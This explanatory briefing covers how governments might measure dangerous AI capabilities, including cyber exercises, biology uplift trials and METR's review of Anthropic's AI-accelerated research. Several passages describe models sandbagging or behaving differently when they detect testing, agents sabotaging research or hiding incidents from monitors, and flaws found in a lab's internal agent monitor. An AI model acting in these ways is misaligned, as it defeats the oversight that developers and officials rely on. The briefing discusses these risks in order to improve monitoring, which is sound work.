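A test of ability might show that the model can carry out an entire break-in by itself, and a trial of uplift might show that it triples an amateur's chances of success. Yet the number of break-ins might rise by only 40%, from 10 to 14. A reader who sees just one of these results in a headline might conclude from the first that companies are defenceless, or from the last that the model is fairly harmless. Governments want to know what a model can do even when it causes little harm, because safeguards can fail quickly. If someone steals the model's weights and removes its refusals, the number of break-ins could rise from 14 to 30.

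Automated AI research fits this scheme less well, because it can cause trouble without anyone misusing the model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes two main worries: faster research could bring forward other dangerous abilities before defences are ready, and people could lose track of research that AI mostly carries out. It also describes possible benefits, such as the detailed logs that AI agents leave, which make their work easier to audit than a person's.

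### Can a general metric stand in for a direct test?

Using a general index to gauge danger makes sense if dangerous ability rises with general ability, if that relationship still holds for new models, and if officials can identify the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

There is good evidence for the first assumption. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) calculated a general capability score for dozens of models and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Models with higher general scores also did much better on questions about topics relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This is unsurprising, since a model that reads scientific papers well will also read the dangerous ones well. The paper's main concern was that many supposed safety benchmarks largely measured general ability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety.

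A correlation across dozens of models may tell an official little about the handful at the frontier. If the correlation is *r* across all models, and the general scores of the leading ones vary only *u* times as much, the correlation among the leading ones is approximately

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

If general scores and hacking ability have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, and this year's models have a quarter of the overall spread in general scores, the correlation among this year's models is 0.46. The general score would still separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one, but it would be a poor guide to which of this year's models is best at hacking.

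Developers can weaken the relationship between general ability and dangerous capabilities by training a model for one field or removing material on another from its training data. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so it could barely reflect Claude Mythos Preview's advance in exploiting software flaws. General ability is also a poor guide to whether a model will refuse a criminal's request, since Ai2 found that reasoning and safety are separate dimensions.

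The third assumption is the weakest. Suppose the first model to complete a realistic cyberattack in testing has an ECI score of 160. An official can't conclude that a model scoring 155 is safe, because ECI scores have uncertainty ranges of seven or eight points, and the lower-scoring model may specialise in security or might succeed with more tokens. The official also needs the results of the direct test to know that the first successful model scored 160.

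A general index is therefore reasonable evidence that danger is rising across the field, but it is a poor way to rule out a specific dangerous capability in a particular model.

### Uplift trials in biology

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers give some participants access to AI, let the others use only the internet, and compare what the groups achieve.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest such trial in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together modelled part of a workflow for engineering viruses. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing a set sequence of the tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

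With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it about 70% of the time. The researchers' later analysis of all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have been a slight hindrance or may have more than doubled the chances. People with AI also tended to start tasks more readily and get further through them. Overall, the results indicate that these models did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers within about eight weeks, but may have helped somewhat.

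AI made a much larger difference on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of tasks, including tests of virology knowledge and of programming for biology. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, because the novices didn't know how to use the models' full ability. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards. But the groups were small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written tasks, and 47 with technical training did the programming tasks.

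The two studies are compatible, because much laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model. Many biology benchmarks consist of questions experts wrote in technical language. A model can answer these well and still be of little help to someone who has never kept cells alive in a dish.

A briefer who quotes either study should give the date of the models it tested. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Developers had released stronger models by then and have released several more generations since.

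### Multi-step cyber exercises

AISI tests cyber ability by putting an agent inside a simulated company network and measuring how far it gets. Its best-known exercise, a simulated 20-hour attack, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it.

Counting steps gives more warning than recording only success or failure. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Both would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure. In April 2026, with a larger budget, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

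Once models can sometimes finish a task, their pass-or-fail scores can rise very fast. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent with about a 96% chance of success on each step would finish 30% of the time, and one with a 98% chance would finish 52% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows why an official shouldn't expect a long gap between a model's first success and routine success.

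These figures date from the spring, and developers have released much stronger models since. They also measure ability rather than harm, because the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and setting off alarms did not count against the agent. A good security team might have stopped the attack at an early step, but a small firm or a local council, with weaker defences, might resemble the simulation more closely.

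### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research has no test equivalent to a simulated network. A measure would need to show whether a company is improving its models faster than it used to, and how much of the change is due to AI. Most of the evidence for this is inside the companies.

Anthropic invited METR to examine how fast the company was improving its models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked from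 these records and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

#### What "twice as fast" rests on

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised it. This range is the team's judgement based on all the evidence, including evidence that isn't public.

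The narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies to only one input, the 1.9-fold acceleration in AECI scores. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out, and not the uncertainty from the choice of models.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's own figures more than the combined ones.

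#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these.

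Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. His argument concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the compute in a final training run. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them on. He uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

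With no extra research compute, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of progress. If research compute has also doubled, labour productivity only has to double. Part of this dispute is about accounting, since Anthropic bought some compute because AI had made its researchers faster, and that compute arguably counts partly as AI's contribution. But the dispute matters for policy, because if Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress more than METR's 80% implies.

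Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead starts from the doubled pace of progress and estimates how much more productive the researchers must be. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so she reasons that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement scales with the square root of labour, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. She settles on about 10 times, with wide uncertainty, because good ideas run out sooner when people find them faster.

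Cotra's figure is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported on average, but this is weak confirmation because the staff answered with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55, a two- to threefold gain in methods would require labour to be 3.5 to 7.4 times as productive.

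Earlier staff surveys had similar problems. After Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how the question was worded and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) criticised another survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary of that survey also counted a missing answer as a "no". Even accurate answers about personal speed would not measure the company's progress, because an experiment written in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

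#### A threshold inside the error range

The estimate matters because Anthropic has committed itself to a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

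METR's range of 1.3 to 3 doesn't show whether the speedup has reached the threshold of two, because the range includes values on both sides of it. Someone has to decide whether the company must take the precautions when its best guess reaches two, or as soon as two becomes a serious possibility. Anthropic's August report shows how much the wording can matter. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. From other numbers in that version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. An official who read only the public version would have thought the company had more time than its own figures suggested.

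METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### What the redactions do to the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR also listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, which, according to Bot Mutiny, include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redacted details could help rival developers go faster, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

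METR, to its credit, discloses other reasons for caution about its independence. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, and METR could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A briefer can cite "about twice as fast" as the judgement of informed outsiders, but shouldn't present it as a measurement that others could repeat.

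Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research entirely. He sees only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people, and says the company hasn't reached that point. METR likewise found that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

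### What companies could report routinely

METR's study was based on a single visit, and regular figures would show whether the pace is still changing. In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of three internal measurements and said it would give outside evaluators access to monitor them.

The measurement closest to recursive self-improvement is the share of AI research that AI performs. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a scale on which AI moves from collaborating with people to leading, for example by choosing the direction of research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The meaning of that figure depends on the unit counted. If Claude led 26 tasks of one hour each while people led 74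 tasks of eight hours each, it would lead 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the hours. The few decisions that people still make may also be the most important ones.

Anthropic's second measurement covers oversight of AI agents, which matters more as agents delegate work to other agents. It could reveal a danger that a capability score can't, because two companies with equally capable models may supervise them very differently.

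The third is the allocation of compute. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research, so outsiders could check it more easily than a company's opinion of who led a project. Allocation figures would show, for instance, whether a company was moving chips from serving customers to running its own research agents. But they would be published only as long as the company was willing. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

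Chan and colleagues proposed a longer list of 14 metrics in March 2026. Several would show whether human supervision is keeping up, which might not be visible in Anthropic's summary figures.

| Metric | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of human review | Whether reviewers are catching mistakes | Checks designed for human errors may miss AI ones |
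| How researchers divide their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to supervising it | Time spent reviewing says little about how carefully people review |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much damage a faulty agent could do | Staff may approve exceptions, or requests they haven't read |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | It also rises when a company does larger training runs |
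| Incidents in which AI undermined research | Whether agents need closer supervision | The count leaves out anything an agent managed to hide |

These metrics are more useful together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while the share of defective work is falling, the company may have better models. If both are rising, the company has a problem that it couldn't detect from either figure alone.

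Chan and colleagues also recommend testing oversight by instructing an AI system to sabotage research and counting how often the company's monitoring catches it. METR and Redwood Research ran a related three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its live systems, but that METR has not verified this.

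Most of the 14 metrics are lagging indicators, because they record automation that has already happened. They could also rise only slightly when the most important change occurs. Suppose AI does 95% of the work on a new model, but every project waits for a person to choose its direction. If AI took over that last 5%, research might suddenly become several times faster, but a metric of AI's share of the work would rise by only five points.

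### Why a reassuring result may be wrong

#### Tests that no longer rule anything out

If a model fails an easier version of a dangerous task despite a serious effort by the testers, it probably can't do the dangerous task itself. Companies have mainly used this argument to claim that their models are safe. The argument no longer works once a model passes, because the test can't show whether the model could also do the harder, dangerous task.

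Developers have been running out of tests that their models fail. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations by February 2026. In a forum thread collected by wunan, METR's Hjalmar Wijk said that a company's tests of AI research ability were all close to saturation, and that little was left to rule out an imminent, dramatic acceleration.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, but did not think the report had shown this. METR based its conclusion on its own tests and on the absence of public reports of the model automating a major field. It also objected that the report had concentrated on full automation, because AI could speed up research a great deal before then.

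#### Models that suspect a test

Leading models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them, and some behave differently as a result. Chan and colleagues warn that tests of misbehaviour may therefore understate how often models misbehave in real use.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, success is stronger evidence that it has an ability than failure is that it lacks one. The model might deliberately fail a hacking test, but it can't take over a simulated network that it doesn't know how to attack unless it cheats, so testers still need to check how it succeeded. When it recognises a test of its behaviour, bad behaviour is more worrying than good behaviour is reassuring.

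#### Results that depend on the tester

Testers with small budgets find less capability, as AISI's experiments with token limits showed. Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or they may record a refusal as a lack of capability. That mistake would be serious for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away.

A report that a model "failed to complete" a dangerous task should state whether the model's safeguards were on and what budget and tools it had. Without these details, an official can't tell whether a determined attacker would fail too.

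#### Models the public can't test

Public figures cover released models, but a company's staff may have been using a better one for months. METR therefore dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz writes that with only public models on the chart, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible and raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

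If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as they have recently, a public time horizon that describes four-month-old technology would be less than half the current one. The gap matters most for automated research, since a model can help build its successor without being released. Cyber ability is also a concern, because someone could steal the weights or the model could act against instructions within the company's network.

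### Comparing the metrics as warnings

The ratings below are judgements about how useful each metric is for tracking dangerous capabilities. A metric with a low rating here may still be good for budget or purchasing decisions.

| Metric | Warning time | Closeness to harm | Resistance to gaming | Public availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Long: developers know it before training | Low: ignores better methods and what the model learned | Medium: engineers keep records, but distilled models need little compute | Low: many companies stopped disclosing it in 2024 |
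| Pretraining loss | Long: exists before reinforcement learning | Low: measures only text prediction | Low under a limit: a developer can raise it at little cost | Low: companies use different test data |
| Benchmark scores | Medium: appear at launch | Low to medium: depends on the subject | Low: developers can train for the test | High |
| Composite indexes | Medium: appear at or after launch | Low to medium: can miss one dangerous skill | Medium: a single inflated score has less effect | High for released models |
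| Cost per task | Medium: shows when an ability will be affordable | Medium: indicates who could use it | Medium: prices may include discounts | Medium: prices are public, token use often isn't |
| Time horizon | Medium: a trend supports cautious projections | Medium: relevant to cyberattack and research, less to laboratory work | Medium: METR runs the tests, but some solutions are public | High for released models |
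| Economic value | Short: follows adoption | Low: leaves out harms | Medium: customers' money is hard to fake, but accounts can flatter | Medium: companies choose what to announce |
| Direct tests of dangerous ability | Medium: partial success precedes full success | High: the task resembles the harmful one | Medium: models may hold back and companies may test too little | Medium: testers withhold sensitive details |
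| Uplift trials | Short: results take months | Very high: real people attempt the task | High: random assignment and goals set in advance | Low: there are few trials |
| Research-automation measures | Medium: tests lead, but most other figures lag | Medium: faster research brings other dangers forward | Low: companies collect and define the data | Low: METR had to leave out most of its best evidence |
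| Incident counts | None: the incident has happened | Very high: they record actual harm or attempts | Low: companies and victims decide what to report | Medium: many incidents stay private |

Metrics that give early warning tend to measure harm only indirectly. Compute can be measured before a model exists, while incidents happen only after people have used it. Better compute or incident metrics won't remove this trade-off, so governments need both kinds.

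The table also shows why public debate relies so much on indexes and time horizons. They are free, published regularly and easy to chart, while the most relevant evidence on biology comes from a handful of trials and that on automated research is largely secret.

### A filter first, then a test

Direct tests need specialists, secure facilities and sometimes months of participants' time, which is too much to run them on every model that developers release. Compute and general indexes take much less work to measure, and an official can use them to apply the same rule to every company. A general measure may also give some warning of dangers that nobody has designed a test for.

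The reason to rely on direct tests is that missing a dangerous model could lead to deaths, while testing a harmless one wastes money. A general filter is most likely to miss unusual models, such as a small one that its developer trained specially for biology.

Combining the two requires choosing a threshold. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, ten of them have a dangerous capability, and a full set of direct tests costs $500,000 per model.

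| Approach | Models tested | Cost | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 200 | $100 million | 0 |
| Test those above a high general score | 30 | $15 million | 2 |
| Test those above a lower score | 60 | $30 million | 1 |
| Lower score, plus any model trained specially in biology or security | 70 | $35 million | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and a real test would also miss some dangerous models. But the last row illustrates how adding a rule for specialised models can be cheaper than lowering the line until it includes them. The rule adds $5 million to the cost in the row above, whereas testing all the remaining models would add $70 million.

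An index is a better filter than compute for models that already exist, because a fixed compute threshold catches fewer of the capable ones as methods improve. Compute is more useful before a model is trained, because a regulator can apply a threshold to a planned training run, even if the company intends to use the model only internally. The regulator can then arrange the direct tests before staff use it.
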